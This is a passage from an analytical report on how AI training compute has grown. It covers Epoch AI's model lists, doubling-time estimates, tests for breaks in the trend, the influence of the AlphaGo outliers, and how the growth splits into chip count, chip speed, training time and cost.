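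The 9.5x probably reflects small models dropping out of Epoch AI's list of language models, as well as catching up at the top. In 2018, the list included many small networks built for standard text benchmarks, and the smallest took about 10¹⁵ FLOP to train. The smallest language model listed for 2024 took 9 × 10²². Training compute for the smallest listed model thus rose about 90-million-fold in under six years, while compute for the largest rose about 80,000-fold, from a Facebook and Google translation model to Llama 3.1 405B. Small models dropping out raise the average just as larger ones entering do, and a regression can't separate the two effects.

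### Single fields and single companies

Training compute has grown more slowly in fields other than language. For 2009 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 6.0 months for vision models (95% interval 5.1 to 7.4) and 4.8 months for language models (4.1 to 6.2). Compute for models from smaller fields, such as speech and robotics, doubled every 6.8 months when grouped together. The 13 game-playing systems in their data showed no consistent trend, and the interval for the growth rate ran from zero to 1.1 OOM a year. They suggest that different games may be separate fields, or that nobody has steadily tried to scale up game-playing systems.

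According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020, but vision-only models have lagged behind since. The largest vision-only model in Epoch AI's data, Google's ViT-22B from February 2023, used 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 used almost three years earlier.

The largest models now handle both text and images, so the results depend on how researchers label them. Epoch AI's 2024 study counted GPT-4 as a language model, but Epoch's comparison of language and vision models leaves GPT-4 and Grok 4 out of the language series because they also process images. On that definition, the largest language model as of September 2025 was Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. A fit to the top of the series would therefore show growth stopping, even though Grok 4 had by then been trained with 13 times as much compute as Llama.

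Growth rates for individual companies also depend on which models are included. For each company, Epoch AI kept the models that ranked in the company's own top ten at release. It treated Google Brain and DeepMind as one organisation, although they merged only in April 2023, and left out Anthropic, which had released too few models. OpenAI's series begins in August 2017 with a system that played the video game Dota 2 and took 33 times as much compute as GPT-1 did ten months later. This higher starting point helps explain why the growth rate is 5.3x a year for OpenAI's full list but twice that for its GPT models alone.

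Meta's estimated growth rate of 7.1x is higher than Google DeepMind's 4.9x, but the intervals overlap, so the data don't establish that Meta was scaling up faster. The growth of established companies also doesn't determine the growth of the frontier, because newcomers can overtake them. After Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, the next two models to set a compute record on Epoch AI's list were Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from xAI. Data covering only OpenAI, Google and Meta would have included neither.

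### The largest run as a measure of the field

Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting a line to record-setting models, although following only the largest training runs would avoid the need for these definitions. They argue that outliers tend to dominate such a fit, and that records reflect occasional expensive projects more than the upward trend in compute.

In their own data, a few models noticeably affect the growth rate. Record training compute doubled every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022, or every 7.5 months without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of the system. Removing those two models increased the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because few later models had beaten AlphaGo Zero's record.

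The same problem affects comparisons between two records. Sevilla and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis in which Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Over roughly the same years, the training compute of ordinary-sized models in Sevilla and colleagues' data kept doubling about every six months.

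AlphaGo Zero may not have been the largest model of 2017. Epoch AI now estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200 of OpenAI's 2018 estimate. A Google translation system from September 2016 used ten times as much, according to Epoch AI's current list. With Epoch AI's figure, the growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be about 1,400-fold instead of 300,000-fold. Revising one model in a list of hundreds by this much would barely affect the growth rate for notable models, but it can change which models count as the largest over several years.

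The record also rises in jumps. On the current list, it rose by a third between September 2016 and early September 2019, then 36-fold in about eight months, ending with GPT-3. A growth rate measured between two records therefore depends heavily on which two are chosen.

Even without outliers or bad estimates, the largest run can grow when the typical one doesn't, because releasing more models gives more chances for an unusually large run. Suppose that log compute follows a normal distribution with a constant mean and a standard deviation of 1 OOM. If developers release 10 models a year, the largest should use about 1.54 OOM more compute than the typical model, or 35 times as much. If they release 100, the largest should use about 2.51 OOM more, or 320 times as much, so the expected record for the year is about nine times higher.

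A ninefold rise over ten years is 1.25x a year. With a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is closer to the scatter in the real data, the record rises 28-fold, or 1.4x a year. An increase from 10 models to 100 is also realistic, since Epoch AI's list has 8 notable models from 2012 and about 60 from 2021. The gap between frontier and notable models has grown by about 1.3x a year, so the increasing number of models could in principle explain all of that growth.

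Whether additional models raise the maximum depends on which laboratories train them. The example assumes that every additional model has the same chance of a huge budget. If most come from small laboratories that could never afford a record-size training run, they add to the count without raising the maximum. Some of the increase in the count also reflects better record-keeping by Epoch AI.

An all-time record drifts further upward as models accumulate. With 10 models a year and no growth in average compute, the record is the largest of 10 models after one year and the largest of 100 after ten, so it also rises about ninefold.

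These effects are much too small to account for most of the growth in compute. The largest runs grew by nine orders of magnitude from AlexNet to Grok 4, and a tenfold increase in the number of models accounts for only one or one and a half of those. The number of record-setting models is also evidence of real growth. If compute had no trend, the nth model on a list would have a 1/n chance of being the largest so far. Epoch AI's list of 428 models would then be expected to contain six or seven records, but it contains about 28.

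### Matching the models to the question

A government that wants to predict when a training run will first cross a compute threshold needs the frontier trend, because a single run is enough to cross it. To predict how many developers a law will cover, it also needs the distribution of models below the record. For both purposes, the running top ten gives a more stable growth rate than the record-setting models do. The forecast should still start from the largest recent runs, because a line fitted to the top ten lies below the largest of them.

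The trend for notable models is a better guide to the compute behind influential AI research in general. It is of little use for estimating the compute of the next flagship chatbot, for which the trend for top language models since 2020 is the closest match. Someone studying a single company can use that company's own models, but the interval for OpenAI is wide, from 2.5x to 10.2x a year.

Growth rates are harder to compare between fields, because a field that starts far below the frontier can grow much faster than the frontier until it catches up. A forecaster who sees training compute for robotics or biology models growing 10x a year should first check how far it is below that of the largest language models. If it is 1,000 times smaller and the frontier is growing 5x a year, it would catch up in about ten years, and after that catching up could no longer explain the 10x rate.

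## Whether one constant rate fits the record

Every growth rate cited so far comes from fitting one straight line to the logarithm of training compute. A regression gives a slope even if growth sped up or slowed down halfway, so the slope doesn't prove that the rate was constant. To check, researchers fit other curves to the same models and see whether any fits better.

### The rival curves

The single exponential, ln C(t) = a + gt, has the same slope throughout. A change of slope gives it two, one on each side of a break date τ:

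ln C(t) = a + g₁t, before τ

ln C(t) = a + g₁τ + g₂(t − τ), after τ

The two lines meet at τ, so the growth rate changes there but compute doesn't jump. A jump in level adds a constant J to the later line and so multiplies compute by e^J at τ. Epoch AI tests a version of the jump in which the slope can also change at τ.

Hyperbolic growth has no break. Its growth rate rises smoothly with the level of compute, as might happen if bigger models earned enough to pay for disproportionately bigger ones:

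dC/dt = kC^(1+b), which makes the growth rate kC^b

Growth is exponential when b = 0. When b is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks steadily until it reaches zero at a finite date, when compute would be infinite. A hyperbolic curve can therefore describe only a limited period.

Logistic growth bends the other way. Its growth rate, r(1 − C/K), falls towards zero as compute approaches a ceiling K:

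C(t) = K / (1 + Ae^(−rt))

The constant A sets the starting level. While compute is far below the ceiling, Ae^(−rt) is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately (K/A)e^(rt), an exponential with growth rate r. When the logistic curve has reached a given percentage of the ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential. The table shows this for compute that starts out growing 5x a year.

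| Share of ceiling reached | Current annual factor | Shortfall from the exponential | Years since 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9x | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 4.3x | 10% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.2x | 50% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.2x | 90% | 4.2 |

A shortfall of 10% can't be detected in data where a typical model is a factor of 30 above or below the trend line. Most of the slowdown then happens in under three years. Early data also can't show where the ceiling is, because a curve with a ceiling 100 times today's level differs today by only about 1% from one with a ceiling 10,000 times today's level.

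*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about the length of the tasks that AI models can finish. It keeps an exponential fit to 12 frontier models because the data show no sign of levelling off, which makes the date of any plateau "essentially impossible to predict". *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes modelling such progress instead as the product of several S-shaped curves, one for each component technology. It proves that this product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as components level off, and finally stops growing. The proof assumes that every component has a ceiling and that no new ones arrive, so it is not evidence that a plateau is coming.

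On a logarithmic axis, a product of well-separated S-curves looks like a series of straight segments, each flatter than the last. Under this model, a change to a lower slope on a compute chart could be the point where one segment ends and the next begins.

### The break around 2010

OpenAI estimated that training compute doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. The earlier rate comes from a 2019 addendum that extended the analysis back to the perceptron, an early neural network that OpenAI dates to 1959. For older systems, OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because many papers left out details of the computer. This imprecision matters little over half a century, since moving one end of a 53-year line by a factor of ten changes its slope by about 0.02 orders of magnitude a year. OpenAI also saw little effect from the booms and busts in AI research.

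Sevilla and colleagues found the same break with more models. From 1952 to 2010, compute for their 19 models doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17.0 to 29.3. From 2010 to 2022, compute for 98 models doubled every 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2). The intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. The fitted line reached 6 × 10²² FLOP in early 2022, nearly three million times the figure of about 2 × 10¹⁶ it would have reached at the old rate.

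The growth rate changed without a clear jump in the amount of compute. The earlier line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one starts at about 10¹⁵, a small gap for data this scattered.

The deep learning era conventionally starts with AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. Researchers were training image-recognition networks on graphics chips by 2006, networks about as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010, and speech recognition researchers turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. The choice of start date barely affects the growth rate, since the doubling time is 5.7 months with a 2012 start and 5.6 months with a 2010 start.

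Epoch AI has suggested that the change around 2010 may be part of a smooth acceleration. Hyperbolic growth offers a simple way to check this, because its doubling time falls by the same amount each year. The doubling time fell from 21.3 months in 1981 to 5.6 months in 2016, the midpoints of the two periods, or by about 0.45 months a year. At that rate, it would have been 6.9 months in 2013, 4.3 months in 2019 and about one month in 2026, and compute would become infinite around 2028.

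Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 6.7 months from 2016 to 2022. Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models is 5.2 months. Two constant growth rates, one before about 2010 and one after, describe the change around that year much better than a single smooth curve does.

### One slowing trend or two separate ones

Sevilla and colleagues divide the record into three eras. The Pre Deep Learning Era ends in 2010, when the Deep Learning Era begins. The third, the Large-Scale Era, begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go-playing system. It overlaps with the second, because ordinary models continued on their old trend while a few companies trained much larger ones.

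If ordinary and large-scale models follow separate trends, the training compute of ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The 16 large-scale models started two to three orders of magnitude higher, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1). Alternatively, all the models follow a single trend, in which compute grew very quickly until about 2017 and then more slowly.

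Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) provided the evidence for a slowdown. Lyzhov counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a run using roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The first model on Epoch AI's list to exceed that amount of compute was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, nearly three years later.

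Sevilla and colleagues prefer separate trends for the largest models and ordinary ones because a single fast trend had failed to predict the years after 2017, and because the largest projects seemed to reflect a sharp change in funding. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Training compute for ordinary models also grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2016, with doubling times of 5.3 and 5.9 months.

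The paper lists 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of its threshold for large-scale models. Lower thresholds gave similar doubling times of 10.7 and 11.6 months, but with so few models, the slower growth might be noise, according to the paper. Without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the slowdown among record-setting models almost disappeared, with a doubling time of 7.2 months for 2009 to 2016 and 7.5 months afterwards.

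The two trends also couldn't both have kept their growth rates for long. The large-scale line was about 1,300 times higher than the ordinary one in 2016 but only 30 times higher in early 2022. At those rates the lines would have met around 2027, yet a large-scale model by definition uses far more compute than its contemporaries.

Later models suggest that the large-scale rate, a doubling every ten months, was the one that changed. Extending that trend line from early 2022 gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁴ for December 2023, when Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 10 and 12 times as much. Record-setting models normally sit above a fitted line, but the largest model on Epoch AI's current list in early 2022 was only about 2.5 times above it, so frontier compute then grew faster than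 the line.

### Scoring the curves

A curve with more parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a fair comparison has to charge for the extra ones. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this. With normally distributed errors it is

BIC = n·ln(mean squared error) + k·ln n + a constant

where n is the number of models and k the number of parameters. The lowest score wins. With 333 models, each additional parameter adds ln 333, or 5.8 points, so it has to reduce the squared error by about 1.7% to pay for itself.

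Epoch AI used the criterion in 2024 to compare four curves on each of several groups of models. Epoch AI didn't fit a logistic curve. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Curve | Notable models | Frontier models | Frontier without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Top ten language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 1351.9 | 239.3 | 222.4 | 151.2 |
| Change of slope | 1358.1 | 201.4 | 201.5 | 136.3 |
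| Jump in level | 1361.3 | 195.1 | 203.2 | 135.7 |
| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 | 276.1 | 261.6 | 169.9 |

For notable models since 2010, the single exponential has the best score, but this result is not robust. When Epoch AI refitted the curves to 1,000 bootstrap samples, the curve with a change of slope scored better than the single exponential in 42% of them, the curve with a jump in 46%, and the hyperbolic curve in 24%. The best break date was December 2018, with an interval from November 2013 to October 2023, which covers most of the record.

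The straight line's lead over the change-of-slope model also depends on how one counts parameters. The change-of-slope formula has two more parameters than a straight line, the new slope and the break date, but the significance tests that Epoch AI published with the scores match a count of three extra parameters. With two, the change-of-slope model's score would drop to 1352.3, nearly tying the straight line. Counting three is defensible because searching through every possible break date gives a curve more chances to fit noise than an ordinary parameter does. With either count, the data on notable models are consistent with a constant rate and too scattered to exclude a moderate change.

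For frontier models, both curves with a break scored about 40 points better than the single exponential. They fit better in every bootstrap sample, while the hyperbolic curve always fit worse. Frontier growth slowed to 3.3x a year after the break, compared with 5.3x for a single line through the whole period. Epoch AI's tables confusingly label this change of slope "discrete acceleration".

In *Scaling AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) had already found a slowdown with a different rule for selecting models. He used models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder, and a line with a change of slope fit them better than a straight line by 32 BIC points. He describes a difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong.

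A lead of 38 points would mean odds of more than 100 million to one if these models' errors were independent, but they aren't. The top-ten rule may also exaggerate the slowdown, since it becomes more selective as a list grows, and Epoch AI's current list has only 16 models from 2010 to September 2012. Lohn's rule doesn't depend on the length of the list, so his result is some evidence that selection doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

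Epoch AI also cross-validated the curves by dividing the models into ten groups, fitting each curve to nine and measuring the squared error on the tenth. For notable models, all four curves had errors between 3.24 and 3.28. For frontier models, allowing a change of slope reduced the error from 0.74 to 0.63, but without the two AlphaGo systems the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.51. The change of slope therefore does little to improve predictions of individual models, although it gives a clearly better BIC.

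The two tests gave conflicting results for Google DeepMind's top models. A fit with a jump in level scored 34 BIC points better than the single exponential but had a larger cross-validation error, 1.50 against 1.37. Epoch AI kept the single exponential for that company.

### The weight of two AlphaGo systems

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have a large effect on the estimated size of the slowdown. Epoch AI reported the frontier growth rate after the break with and without them:

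| Curve | With both systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Change of slope | 3.3x a year (2.8x to 4.1x), break in January 2018 | 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x), break in January 2018 |
| Jump in level | 4.4x a year (3.7x to 5.3x), break in June 2018 | 4.8x a year (3.8x to 6.0x), break in August 2018 |

The intervals are 90% intervals. Over five years, the highest rate in the table implies about six times as much growth as the lowest. Both systems came out in October 2017, and their estimated compute was far above that of other models at the time. When the two lines must meet at the break, such high points just before it raise the meeting point, which makes the earlier line steeper and the later line flatter. Allowing a jump at the break lets the later line start lower and rise faster.

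Epoch AI preferred the fit that allows a change of slope and excludes the two systems, which gives growth of 4.2x a year after 2018. It argued that the systems were unusual because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That distinction is reasonable, but Epoch AI made it knowing that excluding the two systems would change the result.

Epoch AI has since sharply lowered its compute estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Its current list gives 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Master, about half the new figure for AlphaGo Zero. At those values, the two systems would have ranked fifth and tenth on the list at release, and neither would stand out. The 3.3x estimate was therefore probably too low.

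The revision also weakens Lyzhov's evidence for a sudden stop. On the current list, the largest model's compute rose 29-fold between spring 2015 and spring 2018, and 36-fold between spring 2018 and spring 2021. That is about five doublings in each period, instead of ten in the first and less than one in the second.

The current list still shows a milder slowdown. The geometric mean training compute of the ten largest models to date grew about 7.6x a year from September 2012 to the end of 2014, then 5.3x a year to the end of 2017 and 4.8x a year to the end of 2021. These are simple comparisons between dates, and the first rate is inflated because the list had few models early on. The rates look more like a gradual slowdown than a break in 2018, although a change of slope could still be a good approximation.

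### Was there a compute overhang?

The cause of the slowdown in frontier growth is less certain than the slowdown itself. Epoch AI suggests a "compute overhang", meaning that until about 2018 machine learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by linking more of the chips already on the market. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI calls this explanation plausible but isn't confident in it.

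OpenAI's account of the same years supports the first half of this explanation. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, because systems for training on more chips were rare. Large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 chips. In 2016 and 2017, new methods let developers usefully run many more chips in parallel. None of these steps required building a giant computer, and each could happen only once.

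The threshold of 10²² FLOP is less convincing as a fixed barrier. At 33% utilisation, a run of that size would take a month on about 1,400 K80s, the type of chip used in several of the 2016 projects that OpenAI examined. At 30% utilisation, about 100 of the newer V100s could do it in the same time. Training GPT-3 would have required about 3,200 V100s for a month. Any hardware barrier would therefore have risen with each generation of chips, which fits a gradual slowdown better than a sharp one.

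An overhang would also explain why notable models as a group show no clear break. Most were far below the frontier, so their developers could keep scaling up on existing equipment. But a wave of unusually large projects at the frontier would produce a similar pattern, so we can't tell from this which explanation is right.

Sevilla and colleagues list the global chip shortage as a possible cause of slower growth among large models, but the dates fit poorly because the shortage began in 2020 and Epoch AI's interval for the break ends in August 2019. They also mention budget limits and the difficulty of splitting a huge model across many chips, which is close to the overhang explanation.

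Lohn attributed the slowdown to rising costs and diminishing returns. He noted that the gaps between successive GPT models had doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. But Epoch AI's latest estimate is that training compute for frontier language models has still grown 5x a year since 2020. If rising costs were the main cause of the slowdown, growth should have kept slowing as training runs became more expensive. A one-time loss of easy gains fits the estimate better, though Epoch AI proposed this explanation after seeing the slowdown, and nobody has tested it on data from another field.

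### When a constant rate has held

Training compute seems to have grown at a steady rate when the main limit on it stayed the same. Before 2010, compute for AI grew at about the pace of Moore's law, as it would if researchers had roughly constant budgets and bought whatever computers were available. In the following years, the limit was how many existing chips they could link together. Since about 2018, it has been how quickly companies could pay for and build dedicated clusters. OpenAI similarly attributed the earlier break to a combination of how much compute researchers were able to use and how much they were willing to spend.

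A constant rate also fits only when the list covers the same kind of model throughout, so it doesn't fit while a field is catching up with the frontier. It holds only as an average over several years, because the record rises in jumps.

Within those limits, a constant rate describes recent frontier models well. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 would give 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at GPT-4's release and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ at Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. Its estimates of the compute used to train the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall inside those ranges. Both models were already in the data behind the 4x to 5x figure, so the agreement is a check on consistency rather than a test of the rate's ability to forecast.

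A new break would take years to show up in such data. Suppose that frontier growth fell from 5x to 3x a year. Epoch AI's published tests imply about 90 frontier models in 14 years, or six to seven a year, and those models scatter around the trend line by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM). After one year, the new models would lie 0.11 OOM below the old line on average, with a standard error of almost 0.3. Even if the old line were known exactly, the average shortfall would take about three years to reach twice its standard error. A slowdown that began in 2025 might be indistinguishable from noise until 2028.

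## What the growth rate is made of

Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy faster ones. Each factor has its own growth rate, and together these rates make up g. Splitting g this way shows how much of the growth came from better technology and how much from developers spending more.

### How the growth rates add

The hardware method of estimating training compute multiplies four quantities:

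C = N × S × T × U

N is the number of chips, S the peak speed of each chip, T the training time and U the utilisation. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln C = ln N + ln S + ln T + ln U

The growth rate of each quantity is the slope of its logarithm against time, so

g = g_N + g_S + g_T + g_U

The growth rate of training compute is the sum of its components' growth rates, so its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. If a developer doubles the number of chips and makes training runs 1.5 times as long every year, training compute triples every year.

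Dividing a component's growth rate by g gives its share of the growth. In this example, chips contribute ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, and time contributes ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 37%. Percentage increases can't be split this way. Chips rise by 100% and time by 50%, but compute rises by 200%, because the added chips also run for longer.

### The split since 2018

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the number of chips, the speed per chip and the training time, using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest when released. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 bootstrap samples. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

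| Quantity | Annual factor | Range | Growth rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.52 | 41% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.34 | 27% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.43 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65x | | 1.29 | |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | 1.43 | |

The product, 3.65x a year, is lower than the direct estimate of 4.17x. Over five years, the lower rate gives about half as much compute.

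Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data. Some models have a known training time but no known chip count, and others the reverse, so each line covers a slightly different set of models. If developers stopped publishing chip counts for their largest clusters but still disclosed training times, the line for chip count would lose its highest recent points and become flatter, while the line for training time would still include those models.

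This couldn't happen if every quantity were known for the same models. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the logarithms, with weights that depend only on the dates, so the slopes of the parts would add up exactly to the slope of their product. Epoch AI also multiplied the three quantities for each model that had all of them and fitted a line to the results. The fitted growth rate was 4.27x a year, statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x. The agreement is reassuring but not an independent check, because researchers often estimate training compute by multiplying these same quantities.

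The three-part split leaves out utilisation. Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models, and among these utilisation rose about 1.1x a year (90% interval 1.0x to 1.2x), which would account for 7% of the growth. Including it raises the product from 3.65x to 4.0x. Even if the estimate is right, utilisation can't keep rising at that rate for long. It would go from 30% to 50% in a little over five years and reach 100%, a level real clusters never reach, about seven years after that.

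The shares change somewhat with the choice of models. The number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth among the five largest models at release, compared with 40% among the ten largest in the same test. The start date matters most for chip speed, which grew 1.6x a year in data from 2017 onward and 1.4x from 2018.

A one-time change in number formats may explain some of that difference. According to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, the speed of 47 AI chips doubled every 2.3 years (1.35x a year), and switching from 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit circuits made them another ten times faster. A fit that starts before most developers had switched would include more of that gain.

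Electricity use provides a rough check on growth in the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train frontier models has doubled every year. The power drawn by each chip has risen only a few percent a year. If that rise is 5%, the number of chips grew 1.9x a year, close to the top of the range in the table. The power estimate covers a longer period, so the two figures needn't match exactly.

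Individual models show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's list, training GPT-3 drew 4.8 megawatts and training Grok 3, in 2025, drew about 110 megawatts, 23 times as much. Training compute rose about 1,100-fold between the two, and the remaining factor of about 49 came from chips that did more calculations per watt, longer runs and any gain in utilisation.

### How much comes from longer runs

The common claim that longer runs account for a third of the growth in training compute comes from the table's figure for training time. Other models and periods give much smaller shares.

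| Models | Period | Training time | Training compute | Share from longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at release | Since 2018 | 1.53x a year | 3.65x a year | 33% |
| Five largest language models at release | Since 2020 | 1.4x a year | 5x a year | 21% |
| Frontier models | Ten years to 2025 | 1.15x a year | 4x a year | 10% |
| Notable models | Since 2010 | 1.2x a year | 4.4x a year | 12% |

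The 1.4x in the second row comes from 38 language models, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Epoch AI also stated when it published this figure that training time had contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Both figures can be right for their own periods, but the one-third share doesn't apply to the current rate of 5x a year. Even with training time growing 1.5x a year and compute 4x, the combination most favourable to longer runs, the share is 29%.

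About half of the drop from 33% to 21% comes from slower growth in training time, and the other half from faster growth in the total. The data don't establish that growth in training time slowed, because the ranges for 1.53x and 1.4x overlap.

The third row uses Epoch AI's estimate that training runs became four times longer in ten years. The fourth row uses Epoch AI's fit to notable models, excluding fine-tuned ones. Training time therefore seems to have grown faster in recent years and among the largest models.

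If compute has grown 5x a year since 2020 and training time 1.4x, the other factors together must have grown about 3.6x a year. With chip speed still rising 1.41x a year, the number of chips and utilisation together must have grown about 2.5x a year, far more than the 1.69x a year for the number of chips alone in the fit since 2018.

A preview version of Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* has an estimate that tests this. It calculates how much compute each of 19 frontier language models' training hardware would have delivered in a run of exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. The interval includes 3.6x, so the estimates are compatible, but it is too wide to show how much of the growth came from chip count.

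### Spending and operations per dollar

Training compute is also the money spent on a run multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys:

C = spending × FLOP per dollar

As before, the growth rates of the two parts, spending and FLOP per dollar, add up to g. This split overlaps with the hardware split. Spending on a run is roughly the number of chips times the training time times the hourly cost of using a chip, so more chips and longer runs count as higher spending. Faster chips and better utilisation raise FLOP per dollar, except where a faster chip also costs more.

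Faster chips usually cost more. Epoch AI found that NVIDIA's GB300, sold since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Counting the whole 200-fold gain as cheaper computing would ignore the higher price.

Estimates of spending depend on what counts as the cost of a run, since developers keep their chips afterwards. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted the cost of a run as the value its hardware lost during training, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. At that rate, a cluster worth $100 million at the start of a three-month run would add about $8 million to the run's cost. They estimated that the hardware for GPT-4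 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost only $40 million.

They applied this method and three alternatives to frontier models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023:

| Cost definition | Annual factor | 90% interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost hardware value plus electricity | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's TPU chips | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x | 22 |
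| Renting the chips from a cloud provider | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x | 36 |
| Buying the hardware | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.0x | 40 |

Using cloud prices made the cost estimates about twice as high on average but barely changed the growth rate, because overestimating every cost by the same factor doesn't change how fast costs grow. Excluding Google's chips, called TPUs, changes the growth rate more. Google had never sold TPUs at the time of the study, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to produce. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost $30 million to train on TPUs and GPT-4 cost $40 million, even though Gemini used more than twice as much compute.

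The last row should be lower than the first. Longer runs raise the cost of training but not the price of the hardware, so if training costs grew 2.4x a year and training time 1.2x, hardware purchases should have grown 2.0x. Cottier and colleagues attribute the gap between 2.0x and 2.5x to the two analyses including different models. A difference in the models included is also why the three parts of Epoch AI's hardware split multiply to less than its direct fit.

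These costs exclude salaries. For four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more detail, pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of total development cost.

### Checking the split by cost

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave a higher figure for cost growth, 3.5x a year, and reported that AI chip performance per dollar had grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the 5x estimate for growth in training compute.

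This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the 5x rate describes language models since 2020, while the 1.49x covers chips sold from 2023 to 2025. The 1.49x also has a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x, which would put the product anywhere from 4.8x to 5.8x even if the 3.5x were exact. Epoch AI doesn't give a period for the 3.5x or define the cost given alongside it.

The two figures may also be based on different definitions of cost. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar from the chip's price alone, while Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up only 44% of hardware and energy costs on average. If networking or electricity became cheaper more slowly than chips, FLOP per dollar of total cost would grow more slowly than 1.49x a year.

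Number formats could cause an error in the opposite direction. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long shows no improvement. But training compute is the number of operations, whatever their format, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training could get up to twice as many FLOP per dollar with no change in measured price-performance.

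Performance per dollar also rose unevenly. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Much of the 1.49x therefore comes from a single change of chip generation. That figure also covers newly sold chips, while a training cluster may contain chips bought a year or two earlier.

The older cost estimate can pass the same test if the gain from shorter number formats is included. Cottier and colleagues used a price-performance trend of 1.38x a year. Multiplying that by the 2.4x annual growth in cost gives only 3.3x, compared with Epoch AI's preferred estimate of 4.2x a year for frontier training compute after 2018. But the 1.38x trend holds arithmetic at 32 bits, so it leaves out the one-time, tenfold gain from shorter formats. Spreading that gain over eight years adds a factor of 1.33x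 a year, which raises the product to 4.4x. This is probably an upper estimate, because not every developer would have made the whole switch within those eight years.

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training cost grew at a rate between the two published estimates of 2.4x and 3.5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million to train in 2020 and Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025, both in 2023 dollars. That is a 250-fold increase in just over five years, or 2.9x a year (2.8x to 3.1x, allowing for rounding in GPT-3's cost). Training compute rose about 1,600-fold, or 4.2x a year, so FLOP per dollar rose 1.4x a year.

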